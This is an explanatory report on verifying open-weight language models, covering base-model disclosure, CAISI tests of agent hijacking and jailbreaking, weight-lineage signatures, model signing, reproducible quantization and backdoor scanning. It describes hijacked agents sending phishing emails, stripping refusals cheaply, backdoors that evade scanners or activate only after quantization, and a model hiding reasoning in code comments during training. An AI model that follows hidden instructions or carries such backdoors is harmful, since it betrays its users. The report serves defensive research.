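In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, along with six smaller "distilled" models. It made each of these by fine-tuning an existing model from Alibaba's Qwen family or Meta's Llama family on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. DeepSeek named the base of every model on the day of release. The only reason its report gives for a choice of base is that Llama 3.3 reasoned slightly better than Llama 3.1. DeepSeek tested the finished models on mathematics, science and programming, but the report describes no search for hidden behaviour in the Qwen or Llama weights.

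NVIDIA has also named its base models from the start. When it released the OpenReasoning-Nemotron models in July 2025, it disclosed on Hugging Face that they were built from Qwen2.5 and trained on answers generated by DeepSeek's R1. NVIDIA publishes test scores for such models and statements about bias, privacy and safety, but these cover its own finished models rather than the bases.

In March 2026 Cursor, a coding tool made by the San Francisco company Anysphere, launched Composer 2, a model that writes and edits software. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, the launch materials didn't mention that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor named the base model only after an independent developer had identified it, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base". Moonshot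 said that Cursor had permission through a partnership with the hosting company Fireworks AI. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) carries an update about the base model dated 21 March.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the same month, names Kimi K2.5 and explains how the company chose it. Cursor compared three open models on three tests:

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | GLM-5 |
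|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about programming libraries (higher is better) | 83.2% | 68.9% | 79.2% |
| Errors when recreating a file after many edits (lower is better) | 86 | 66 | 92 |
| Difficulty predicting Cursor's private code (lower is better) | 13.81 million | 11.75 million | 14.11 million |

For the last test, Cursor gave each model the company's own code piece by piece and added up −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the piece that came next. DeepSeek V3.2 did best on two of the three tests, but Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 because it generally performed well and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems.

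All three tests measure ability, so a backdoored copy of Kimi K2.5 could have got the same scores. Cursor's report doesn't describe a security test of the base model. It says Cursor ignored tests of how the candidates act as agents because the next stage, reinforcement learning, rewards a model for good results and can change that behaviour drastically. This training could also make the results of a security test out of date, so a company would need to repeat the test on the finished model.

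Cursor did watch the model during training. When the model began leaving long stretches of reasoning in code comments, Cursor added rewards to correct such habits. It also ran the training tasks on isolated virtual machines with limited internet access. These limits would have contained much of the damage if the model had tried something harmful during training, but customers use the finished agent on their own projects.

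Cursor's staff have also stressed how much of the work was their own. Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, said the base accounted for roughly a quarter of the pretraining, according to The Decoder. For Composer 2.5, which Cursor released on 18 May from the same Kimi checkpoint, handyai (2026), in *Model Drop*, puts Cursor's share of the total computing at 85%. These figures measure effort and don't show how much of the base's behaviour remains, since some backdoors survive heavy retraining and others disappear. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article on Composer 2.5, lists the data Cursor added as undisclosed.

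### Downloaded models inside large companies

In a seven-month investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China examined three companies: Anysphere, the rental platform Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One model handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls.

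DoorDash told the committees that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. The committees also reviewed internal evaluation records, which suggests that the companies tested the models they used, but press accounts of the investigation don't describe what the tests covered.

Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley (2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*) that companies will "ignore security and safety issues" to save money at the start. That may be true of many companies, but he gave no evidence about these three.

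Running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk that customers' data will go to China, but it doesn't change what the model writes. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the committees cited independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned a politically sensitive topic. A company that tested a model only on ordinary requests would miss this. The pattern looks like a backdoor, but it could be an accidental result of training the model to avoid those topics.

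The best time to check a model is before a company depends on it. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model inside a larger system would take up to six months, although it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. A week-long test is easier to justify for a model that is hard to replace.

### What government institutes have tested

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models on 30 September 2025. It compared R1, R1-0528 (a later version of R1) and V3.1 with four American models on 19 sets of tests. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

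Two of the security results matter most to a company that builds on DeepSeek's weights. One concerns agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a website. CAISI found that agents using R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents using the American frontier models. In its simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

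CAISI also tested the models against jailbreaking, which means phrasing a request so that the model ignores its safety training. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

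CAISI's measurements are of particular models, and they would be just as important if those models came from another country. They can't support the much broader conclusion that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, drew from them, that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." CAISI didn't compare foreign models in general with American ones, and several of the American models were closed products from companies with large safety teams. To separate the effect of the country from that of the developer's training, CAISI would need to compare many Chinese and American open models of similar age and ability.

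CAISI's later results suggest that models from the same country can differ a good deal. CAISI (2026) tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), and described it as potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaking than the other Chinese open models it had evaluated. GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models, and it helped develop cyberattacks.

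Results can differ between languages too. In November 2025, CAISI asked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking about politically sensitive subjects and measured how often its answers agreed with Communist Party talking points. The average was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. A company that checked the model only in English could open a Chinese-language service without knowing that agreement was higher in Chinese.

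Outside tests also help check a developer's claims. DeepSeek's published scores made its V4 Pro model look about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI tested it in April 2026 and found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI first reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to make sure it had set the model up properly. It had also committed to its set of tests in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which V4 did poorly.

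CAISI combined the results by treating models like students in an exam. It assumed that a model with ability *θ* has a 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)) chance of solving a task with difficulty *δ*. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converted the abilities to a scale on which every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

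In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, assessed Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards didn't prevent the attempts. The institutes measured what the model could do for an attacker, not whether it would act against its owner. But a company that gives such a capable model access to its systems has more to lose if someone hijacks the model.

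An evaluation also covers only the version the institute tested. Bot Mutiny reports the committees' finding that someone with about $4,400 could cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%, so anyone who downloads a modified copy can't rely on the original's test results. CAISI's published tests of Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K3 don't show how Kimi K2.5 behaves, or how Composer 2 behaves after Cursor's training.

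A model's origin is also a concern because the Chinese government could pressure a developer to plant a backdoor, and none of the tests described here would be likely to find it. The tests also provide no evidence that this has happened. In *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, Chinese experts called the congressional inquiry politically driven. Both governments have an interest in what people conclude, which is a good reason to rely on the measurements more than on either government's description of them.

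### When everyone experiments on the same base

A base model can mislead researchers even if it isn't malicious. In 2025 many researchers studied reinforcement learning in which a model attempts mathematics problems and a program rewards correct answers. Many used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which were free and good at mathematics.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that should have taught it little or nothing. They measured its improvement on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 math problems.

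| What the researchers rewarded | Improvement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Answers chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Answers in the right format | 13.8 |

Training Qwen with random rewards produced almost three quarters of the improvement that correct rewards did. The same random rewards mostly failed to improve Llama and OLMo models. A researcher who had tested a new kind of reward only on Qwen could therefore have reported a property of Qwen as a discovery about the reward.

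Shao and colleagues traced much of the effect to the Python code that Qwen2.5-Math often writes as part of its reasoning. The model can't run this code, but its answers tend to be right more often when they include it. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to more than 90%, even when the rewards were useless. They argued that random rewards could do this because the training procedure limits the size of each update in a way that favours whatever the model already does often.

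Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed a different explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, that the model had been trained on the test questions. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked it to continue, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On problems published after Qwen2.5 came out, it reproduced none. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have been trained on, correct rewards improved Qwen consistently, while random and incorrect ones didn't.

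Chandak, Goel and Prabhu responded that several papers of this kind had used starting scores that were too low. If a model produces the right answer in a form that the grading program rejects, training can raise its score just by teaching it the expected form. All three explanations could be partly true. None implies that reinforcement learning doesn't work, because correct rewards still helped on the new problems.

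Some published scores of derived models may also partly reflect memorized test problems. DeepSeek reported MATH-500 results for its two smallest Qwen-based models, which started from Qwen2.5-Math, a model that may have seen those problems in training.

Researchers can guard against these problems by repeating an experiment on a second family of models, which roughly doubles the computation, and by using test questions newer than the base model. Cursor addressed the second point by testing candidate models on its private code. But when it studied whether better prediction of code leads to better results after reinforcement learning, it used only one Qwen model, at three levels of training. Its positive result may hold for other families, but the experiment didn't test them.

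### Working out a model's ancestry from its weights

Casper and colleagues point out that open models often pass through many hands, which makes it harder to determine who is accountable for harm. If developers don't disclose the base model they used, outsiders may still be able to identify it. A hash won't identify the base, because any further training changes it. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes a way to compare two sets of weights without running either model.

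Most language models are a stack of blocks, each of which adds a correction to the numbers passing through it. In a simple block, one grid of weights takes the numbers in and another turns the result into the correction. Thakur and Khoury multiply the two grids to get a square grid, *M*. They found that training tends to make the numbers on the diagonal of *M* stand out. This happens in unrelated models too, so they subtract the diagonal's average from each number on it and use what remains as the block's signature.

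Here is a made-up example with two-by-two grids. Similarity is 1 for grids with the same pattern and 0 for grids with nothing in common.

| Model | *M* | Signature | Similarity of *M* to the original | Similarity of signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −3, 1 / 2, −1 | −1, 1 / 2, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned copy | −3.1, 1.1 / 2, −0.9 | −1.1, 1.1 / 2, 1.1 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Unrelated model | −1, 2 / 0, −3 | 1, 2 / 0, −1 | 0.55 | 0 |

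The unrelated model looks half related before the subtraction. Real grids have thousands of rows, so signatures of unrelated models almost never match by chance. The method pairs the best-matching blocks of the two models and averages their similarities to get a lineage score. It classifies the pair as related only if this score is higher than the scores of all the models known to be unrelated.

Thakur and Khoury tested this on small language models of about 30 million weights, with 21 related pairs and 24 unrelated ones. Every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair. Quantized copies averaged 0.999, fine-tuned ones 0.980, and copies with 30% to 70% of their weights removed 0.937. They also compared Meta's Llama 2 with ten public models of the same shape. The three known descendants scored 0.996, 0.995 and 0.336, and the seven unrelated models all scored below 0.001. CodeLlama,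 the descendant that scored 0.336, had received a great deal of extra training.

The score also still works after some attempts to disguise a model's ancestry. Shuffling the neurons inside a block doesn't change what the model does, but it removes most of the signal from simpler comparisons of the weights. *M* stays the same because the shuffling cancels out in the multiplication. A determined person can still hide a model's ancestry, with some loss of performance. In one test on small networks, pushing the score down to the threshold made the model 1.5% worse at its task, and pushing it reliably below the threshold made it 12% worse.

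There is still little evidence for large models. With only seven unrelated models for comparison, the chance of a false match is formally guaranteed only to be at most 1 in 8, although the wide gap between the scores suggests that the real risk is much lower. The method works only on models with the same number of blocks and the same width, and it can't be used to determine which of two relatives came first. It also requires both sets of weights, so Cursor's customers couldn't have used it to find Kimi inside Composer 2, whose weights Cursor doesn't give them.

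The method tracks only inherited weights. It counts a model that starts from random weights and learns to imitate another as unrelated, and such models scored about 0.002. DeepSeek's "distilled" models started from Qwen and Llama weights, so the method should link them to Qwen and Llama, but it would not reveal anything they learned from R1.

A high score doesn't mean a model is safe. Suppose the volunteer who quantized the lease model had first trained a backdoor into it. That would probably change the weights about as much as ordinary fine-tuning, so the file would still score close to 1 against Alibaba's original, as an honest conversion would. A low score isn't a sign of danger either, since CodeLlama, a legitimate model from Meta, has one. Ancestry is more useful after someone finds a fault in a base model, because the owners of related models then know to test for the same fault.

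## What would signatures and origin records prove, and what would they cost?

A valid signature on a model proves who signed its files and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't prove that the signer is honest or that the model behaves well. Checking a signature can take almost no extra computer time, but setting up the check takes people time. A larger problem is that a signature on the original model doesn't cover the quantized copies that most people run on their own computers.

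### How to sign a model

On 4 April 2025 a working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of a library for signing models. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, recommend signing a model during training and checking the signature every time someone uses the model. In June the group made its signature format a standard, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*.

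If Alibaba signed Qwen3.8-27B this way, the process would go as follows:

1. A program computes a hash of every file in the model, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer.
2. It puts the names and hashes of the files in a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key that only Alibaba has.
4. Alibaba publishes the signed manifest as a separate file, so the model's own files stay the same.
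5. A user's program checks the signature with Alibaba's public key, hashes the downloaded files again, and compares the results with the manifest.

If an attacker changes a single weight, the file's hash no longer matches the manifest, and editing the manifest too would invalidate its signature.

A private key must be protected, because anyone who steals it can sign models in the owner's name. Sigstore, an open source signing project, replaces it with a key that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signer logs in with, for example, a Google or GitHub account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties the new key to that account. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the signature and certificate then go into a public log, so users can still verify the model after the certificate expires.

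Entries in the log are permanent, so a company can monitor it for signatures it didn't authorise. A thief who takes over the signer's account could still sign a model, but the signature would appear in the log, which helps only if someone is monitoring it.

### What a valid signature proves

A signature provides evidence about two of the four things a user takes on trust: who published the files and whether they have been altered. It can do this even if the hub is compromised. Someone who broke into Hugging Face could replace a model but couldn't sign the replacement as Alibaba without Alibaba's key or account.

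The user has to know whose signature to expect, because an impostor can validly sign a model under their own name. The model's name may not be enough to identify the right signer. For example, NVIDIA's catalogue includes a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 signed by NVIDIA. The signature shows that the files are the ones NVIDIA published, but the user still has to trust that NVIDIA copied Meta's model faithfully.

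An attacker can also misuse a genuine signature. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, points out that someone who controls the storage could substitute an older model signed by the same party. For example, if Alibaba fixed a faulty chat template in a new release, the attacker could keep supplying the old release, and its signature would still be valid. To prevent this, the user's program has to check the model's name and version as well as the signer.

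*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could change it before publication. A company that signed only at publication would then be signing the altered version.

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) lists the sabotage at ByteDance among the attacks that a lack of signature checks makes possible. Whether a check would have exposed it depends on what the intern changed. A check would expose a checkpoint altered after signing, but not changes to the training code, which ByteDance reportedly also alleged.

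Publishers can sign a model's files and also statements about the model. CoSAI's examples are how the model was made and what it scored on a test. The signature proves who made the statement, but the statement can still be false. Users who find out that it is false have a reason to stop trusting the signer.

### Files outside the signature

A signature covers only the files in the manifest. If a publisher signs the weights but not the settings, an attacker can change the settings without invalidating the signature. This could be dangerous, because a flaw in Transformers (CVE-2026-4372) let a settings file start code from another repository. Signing the settings would stop a stranger from editing them, but the signature wouldn't cover code that the settings fetch from elsewhere.

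An attacker might also add a new file without changing the signed ones. CoSAI suggests that hubs could reject models with files that aren't in the manifest. It also says that users can check only the files they need, which saves time when a repository offers the same model in several formats. This is safe as long as the program loads only the checked files.

Chat templates are easy to miss. A GGUF file contains both the template and the weights, so one hash covers both. Repositories with safetensors weights usually keep the template in a separate file, which the publisher has to include in the manifest.

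### Who signs, and who checks?

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its catalogue, NGC, since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says NGC was the first major model hub to do this. Signed models have a badge, but users have to verify the signature themselves. They install a tool, download the model and its signature, fetch NVIDIA's certificate, and run a command. NVIDIA's instructions have users download the certificate from the same service as the model, so an attacker who controlled that service could replace both. Saving the certificate once is safer than downloading it again each time.

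HiddenLayer, which helped develop the standard, reported that Google was prototyping signing too. In its announcement, Sigstore said that Hugging Face and Google's hub Kaggle could build in the library, check signatures when they receive a model, and show the result on the model's page, but it didn't say that either hub had agreed to do this.

There is little public evidence on whether the developers of the most popular open models sign their releases. People from Meta, Microsoft and IBM contributed to the signing standard, but those companies may not sign their own releases. Hugging Face could do more than any single developer by requiring signatures for popular models, and NVIDIA could make that decision if it completes its purchase of Hugging Face.

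Automatic verification appears to be rare. Kliukovkin writes that companies still have to check signatures manually when they start a model. He has proposed adding the check to KServe, a widely used system for running models on clusters of servers. In the proposed strict mode, KServe would not start a model if its signature was wrong, missing or impossible to check. A missing signature has to count as a failure, because an attacker who can replace a model can also delete its signature. But the same attacker could then stop the service from starting, which Kliukovkin considers acceptable.

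A strict rule like this would have blocked the fake Privacy Filter if it had required OpenAI's signature. It would also block every genuine model whose publisher doesn't sign, so a company that adopted it today would have to give up many models or make exceptions for them.

### How long does it take to check a large model?

Almost all of the computer time goes into hashing. A model with 70 billion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. At an assumed speed of 1 gigabyte per second, hashing it takes 140 seconds. The 15-gigabyte lease model would take about 15 seconds.

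Hashing speed depends on the hash function and the computer. Gan and Ghodsi found that GPT2-XL, an 8.6-gigabyte model, took up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor. At that rate, about 0.33 gigabytes per second, the 140-gigabyte model would take about seven minutes.

Sentry does the hashing on a graphics processor instead. An ordinary hash function works through a file in order, so a graphics processor can't split the work among its thousands of small units. Sentry divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes the blocks at the same time. It then joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left. The fastest version was 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on an ordinary processor, depending on the model and hash function. A 269-fold speedup would reduce 26 seconds to about a tenth of a second. Signing the result took another 9 milliseconds.

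Sentry hashes the weights after they reach the graphics processor, so harmful code in a pickle file could already have run. It doesn't cover the settings or chat template, which need a separate check. The largest model tested, GPT2-XL, has only 1.6 billion weights.

Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, say that graphics processors can cut the time to verify a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds. They support this mainly with theoretical limits on memory speed. They also estimate that an ordinary processor would need 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each, which is 1.4 to 2.8 gigabytes per second, somewhat faster than the assumed speed.

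Kliukovkin's measurements suggest that the processor often doesn't limit the speed of hashing. When he downloaded 140 gigabytes of data to a rented server, hashing it during the download added less than 0.1% to the time, because the processor easily kept up with the incoming data. Hashing it afterwards increased the total time from 2,220 to 3,407 seconds, because the server had to read everything back from a slow disk.

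| Way of hashing 140 gigabytes | Extra time |
|---|---|
| At the assumed 1 gigabyte per second | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| At Spoczynski and Melara's estimated speeds | 50 to 100 seconds |
| At Gan and Ghodsi's slowest measured speed | About 7 minutes |
| During the download (Kliukovkin) | Too little to measure |
| After the download (Kliukovkin) | About 20 minutes |

Hashing a 14-gigabyte model afterwards added only 13 seconds, because the server could still hold that much in memory and didn't have to wait for the disk. That works out to about 1 gigabyte per second, so the assumed speed is reasonable when the disk isn't the bottleneck.

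A twenty-minute check can be expensive for a company that starts models often. If a $20-an-hour server waits for the check, each start costs an extra $6.60, and fifty starts a day would add about $120,000 a year. Hashing the file during the download avoids nearly all of this cost. However, the file could change on the disk afterwards, so CoSAI recommends checking again just before loading. A loader has to read the whole file anyway and could hash it at the same time, provided it waited for the result before using the model.

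### The cost in people's time

For *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*, Kalu, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 security practitioners from 13 companies, most of which used Sigstore to sign software. Eight praised how easy Sigstore was to use. One said signing and verifying each take one command. Several were glad they no longer had to distribute or track keys.

The difficulties were mostly in large or secretive organisations. Four practitioners had trouble with the free public service's limits on the number of signatures. Five thought the public log was unsuitable for private work, partly because it could reveal information about unreleased products. Three needed to verify software on computers with no internet connection, which cannot access the log.

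A company can avoid these problems by running its own copy of Sigstore, but then it has to maintain the servers. Practitioners complained about poor instructions for doing this, and only two had succeeded. Kalu and colleagues also heard very little about monitoring the log, even though that is how a company would discover a signature it hadn't authorised.

The interviews don't include costs in hours or money. The researchers also found many participants through people in similar security projects, so the participants may like Sigstore more than most engineers do. As a rough estimate, if running a private copy of Sigstore takes an engineer two hours a week at $100 an hour, it costs about $10,000 a year, or $500 per model for a company that releases 20 models a year. A small publisher that uses the public service might spend only a few minutes on each release. In both cases, labour costs far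 more than computing, as long as the hashing happens during the download.

### Why the original's signature doesn't cover the quantized copy

Someone who runs the lease model on a laptop couldn't use Alibaba's signature to check the file, because the fine-tuning and the quantization both changed the weights. CoSAI says each of these steps needs a new signature. But the volunteer's signature would prove only that the file came from the volunteer, who could also sign a file with a backdoor.

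Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, studied another way to check the volunteer's work, which is to repeat the quantization. If someone else starts with the same inputs and gets exactly the same file, the volunteer can't have changed anything else during that step. Besides the original weights, this person needs to know:

- **The recipe:** how precisely to store each tensor. A popular 4-bit format called Q4_K_M actually mixes several levels of precision, and publishers vary the mixture.
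- **The calibration file:** a record of which weights matter most when the model reads some sample text. Many publishers use one to reduce the loss of accuracy.
- **The environment:** the version of the quantization program, and the compiler, settings and type of processor behind it.
- **Everything else in the file:** for example, the tokenizer and chat template.

Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two had no suitable file. For each of the other 198, Liu and Tsai read the settings at the start of one file and the publisher's description.

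| What a user could find out or obtain | Repositories (of 198) |
|---|---|
| Original weights and any calibration file | 148 |
| Version of the quantization program | 19 |
| Compiler, processor type and rounding setting | 0 |

The 198 repositories came from 61 publishers, none of whom had recorded enough for someone else to repeat the work without guessing. This was partly inevitable, because GGUF has no standard place to record the environment. The count of 148 repositories with original weights available also uses a lenient standard, since a fine-tuned model qualifies if its base model's weights are public. If the repository itself had to include unquantized weights, the count would be 111.

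### Can someone else make the same file?

Although quantization is just arithmetic, the type of processor matters because processors can round at different points in a calculation. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51. The product is 1.5129. If the computer rounds this to 1.51 before subtracting, the answer is 0. If it does both steps together and rounds once at the end, the answer is 0.0029.

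Only some processors combine the steps by default. The quantization program tries several scales for each block of weights and picks the one with the smallest error. When two scales have nearly equal errors, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one it picks, and therefore the stored numbers.

Liu and Tsai tested this with four Qwen repositories from bartowski, a publisher who discloses more than most. They tried to reproduce a Q4_K_M file and a simpler 8-bit file from each repository, using bartowski's unquantized weights and calibration files. They compared only the stored weights, not the settings, which can include file paths from the publisher's computer. The table shows how many of the eight files matched exactly.

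| Information used | x86 processor | Arm processor |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's description | 1 | 1 |
| Description and recipe | 7 | 2 |
| Description, recipe and rounding setting | 7 | 5 |

Little information was missing, and the recipe was recoverable from the published file. One Q4_K_M file never matched because its version of the program adapts to the machine that compiles it, and the researchers couldn't work out which machine bartowski had used. Two of the 8-bit files failed on the Arm processor only because it stores blocks of zeros differently, which doesn't affect the model.

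The calibration file was harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai regenerated one from the same sample text, but none of its 186 sets of values exactly matched the original. The values typically differed by only about 0.005%, but using the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. Publishers therefore need to share the calibration file itself, not just a description of how they made it.

A dishonest volunteer could hide changes among the unexplained differences between copies. Liu and Tsai estimate that someone could make about 2 million small random changes to a model with 1.5 billion weights without exceeding the differences between honest copies. Fewer changes can have a larger effect if they are chosen carefully. Liu and Tsai made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by slightly altering the stored numbers for one word, and their statistical tests didn't detect the change.

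An exact comparison would catch both kinds of change. For the 4-bit formats tested, a single compiler setting made x86 and Arm processors produce identical files. The setting raised the model's prediction error by 0.06%, which was too small to distinguish from chance. In July 2026, someone proposed making it the default in llama.cpp, but the developers had not adopted the proposal by September.

### Letting a few people check for everyone

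Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantizes a model should sign a manifest of all the inputs: the recipe, the environment, and hashes of the original weights and the calibration file. Independent volunteers would then repeat the quantization and publish signed results in a permanent public log. An ordinary user would only have to look up the file in the log.

To check the lease model, someone has to download 54 gigabytes and run the quantization again. It makes little sense for every user to do this, but one honest person can do it for all of them. Independent rebuilding can work on a large scale. For Debian, a version of Linux, it reproduces more than 96% of software packages exactly.

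Checking a random sample of the file would take less work, but a small sample can easily miss small changes. Suppose a file has *N* blocks, an attacker has altered *m* of them, and a checker examines *k* at random. The chance of finding at least one altered block is roughly 1 − e^(−*km*/*N*). A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks. If the attacker altered 100 of them, the checker would have to examine about 810,000 blocks, or 3% of the file, for a 95% chance of finding one. If the attacker altered only one, the checker would have to examine 95% of the file for the same chance.

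Repeating the quantization can't reveal a problem in the original weights. Researchers have built models that behave normally at full precision and misbehave only after someone quantizes them. An honest volunteer could quantize such a model, everyone who repeated the work would get the same file, and the log would correctly show a match. The proposal also doesn't cover the lease firm's fine-tuning, since proving how someone trained a model is much harder.

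### Bills of materials

A bill of materials is a list of what went into a product. Software companies use these lists to find out which of their programs contain a faulty component, and the CycloneDX standard now includes a version for models. A bill of materials for the lease model could list Alibaba's base model, the firm's training data and the volunteer's quantization program.

Such a list is only as reliable as the person who wrote it. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif notes that CycloneDX and a similar standard, SPDX, record a model's ancestry but provide no cryptographic way to verify it. Sharif proposes adding hashes of the original weights, the quantized file and the quantization program. The draft is one person's submission and has no official status. Liu and Tsai point out that the proposal doesn't require the calibration file or enough detail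 to recreate the environment.

Signing a model's bill of materials would show who wrote it and prevent others from changing it undetected, but the author could still leave something out. Cursor could have published a signed bill of materials for Composer 2 that didn't mention Kimi K2.5. That omission would have been harder to excuse than one in a product announcement, but customers would still have needed an outsider to discover it.

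Bills of materials are more useful when publishers are honest and something goes wrong later. If Alibaba found a fault in Qwen3.8-27B, a company with a bill of materials for each model it runs could find every affected copy in a few minutes by searching for the base model's hash.

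## What would it cost to check a model's behaviour or its training?

A test of a model's normal behaviour can cost a few thousand dollars, but it is unlikely to trigger a backdoor. Backdoor scanners are probably cheap to run and find many simple backdoors in small models, though attackers can get around them. Checking a model's training costs far more, and nobody can yet do it at a practical price for the largest models. If many users share one check, each pays very little, but they all depend on the same check.

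### What ordinary tests can reveal

Suppose the lease firm asks a lawyer to check its model's answers on 300 leases. At five minutes per answer and $200 an hour, the lawyer's time costs $5,000, and the computing costs almost nothing. If all 300 answers are right, the firm can be 95% confident that the model gets fewer than about 1% of similar leases wrong.

A test on 300 leases gives good evidence about common mistakes but poor evidence about how the model behaves under rare conditions. If a backdoor's trigger appears in one lease in 10,000, the chance that any of the 300 contains it is only 3%. For a 95% chance of including the trigger, the firm would need about 30,000 leases, and marking them would cost $500,000. If only the attacker uses the trigger phrase, no number of ordinary leases would include it.

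Public benchmarks are cheaper because a program marks the answers. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The models' average accuracy on four standard benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of the average for similar models without a backdoor. Some scores changed by up to 10% on one of the four, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions.

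The researchers suggest that an odd TruthfulQA score could reveal tampering. But they compared each backdoored model with a clean one trained the same way, which a user would not have. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) notes that people who download models typically can't inspect the training data or compare the model with the original weights. The base model's score is a poor substitute, because honest fine-tuning can change scores too.

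A user could also search for the trigger by trying many candidates. Hughes and colleagues inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, into about 150 prompts and counted how often the model misbehaved. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three more sophisticated methods, which adjust a prompt step by step to make bad behaviour more likely, never found the trigger.

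This search takes about 3.6 million answers. A graphics processor that rents for $2 an hour and produces 20 short answers a second would finish it in 50 hours, for $100. The search was easier because the researchers included the real trigger and knew which behaviour to look for. A user who had to try every pair of tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 would need about 375 billion answers, which would cost about $10 million.

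The search also produces false leads. In one Llama model, a typical random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests, so a high score for a token was weak evidence of a backdoor. In one Qwen model, 344 candidates scored higher than the real trigger.

The trading firm Jane Street set a public puzzle with three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion weights. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon describes starting with random prompts and lists this among the ideas that "didn't quite work".

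### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that doesn't need to know the trigger or the bad behaviour in advance. The team, all at Microsoft, found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner uses this in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue. It does this 510 times with different settings, and the model often writes out its training examples, trigger included.
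2. It collects pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each piece in front of a few ordinary questions and looks for signs of a trigger.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious pieces and measures whether any of them drastically changes the model's answers.

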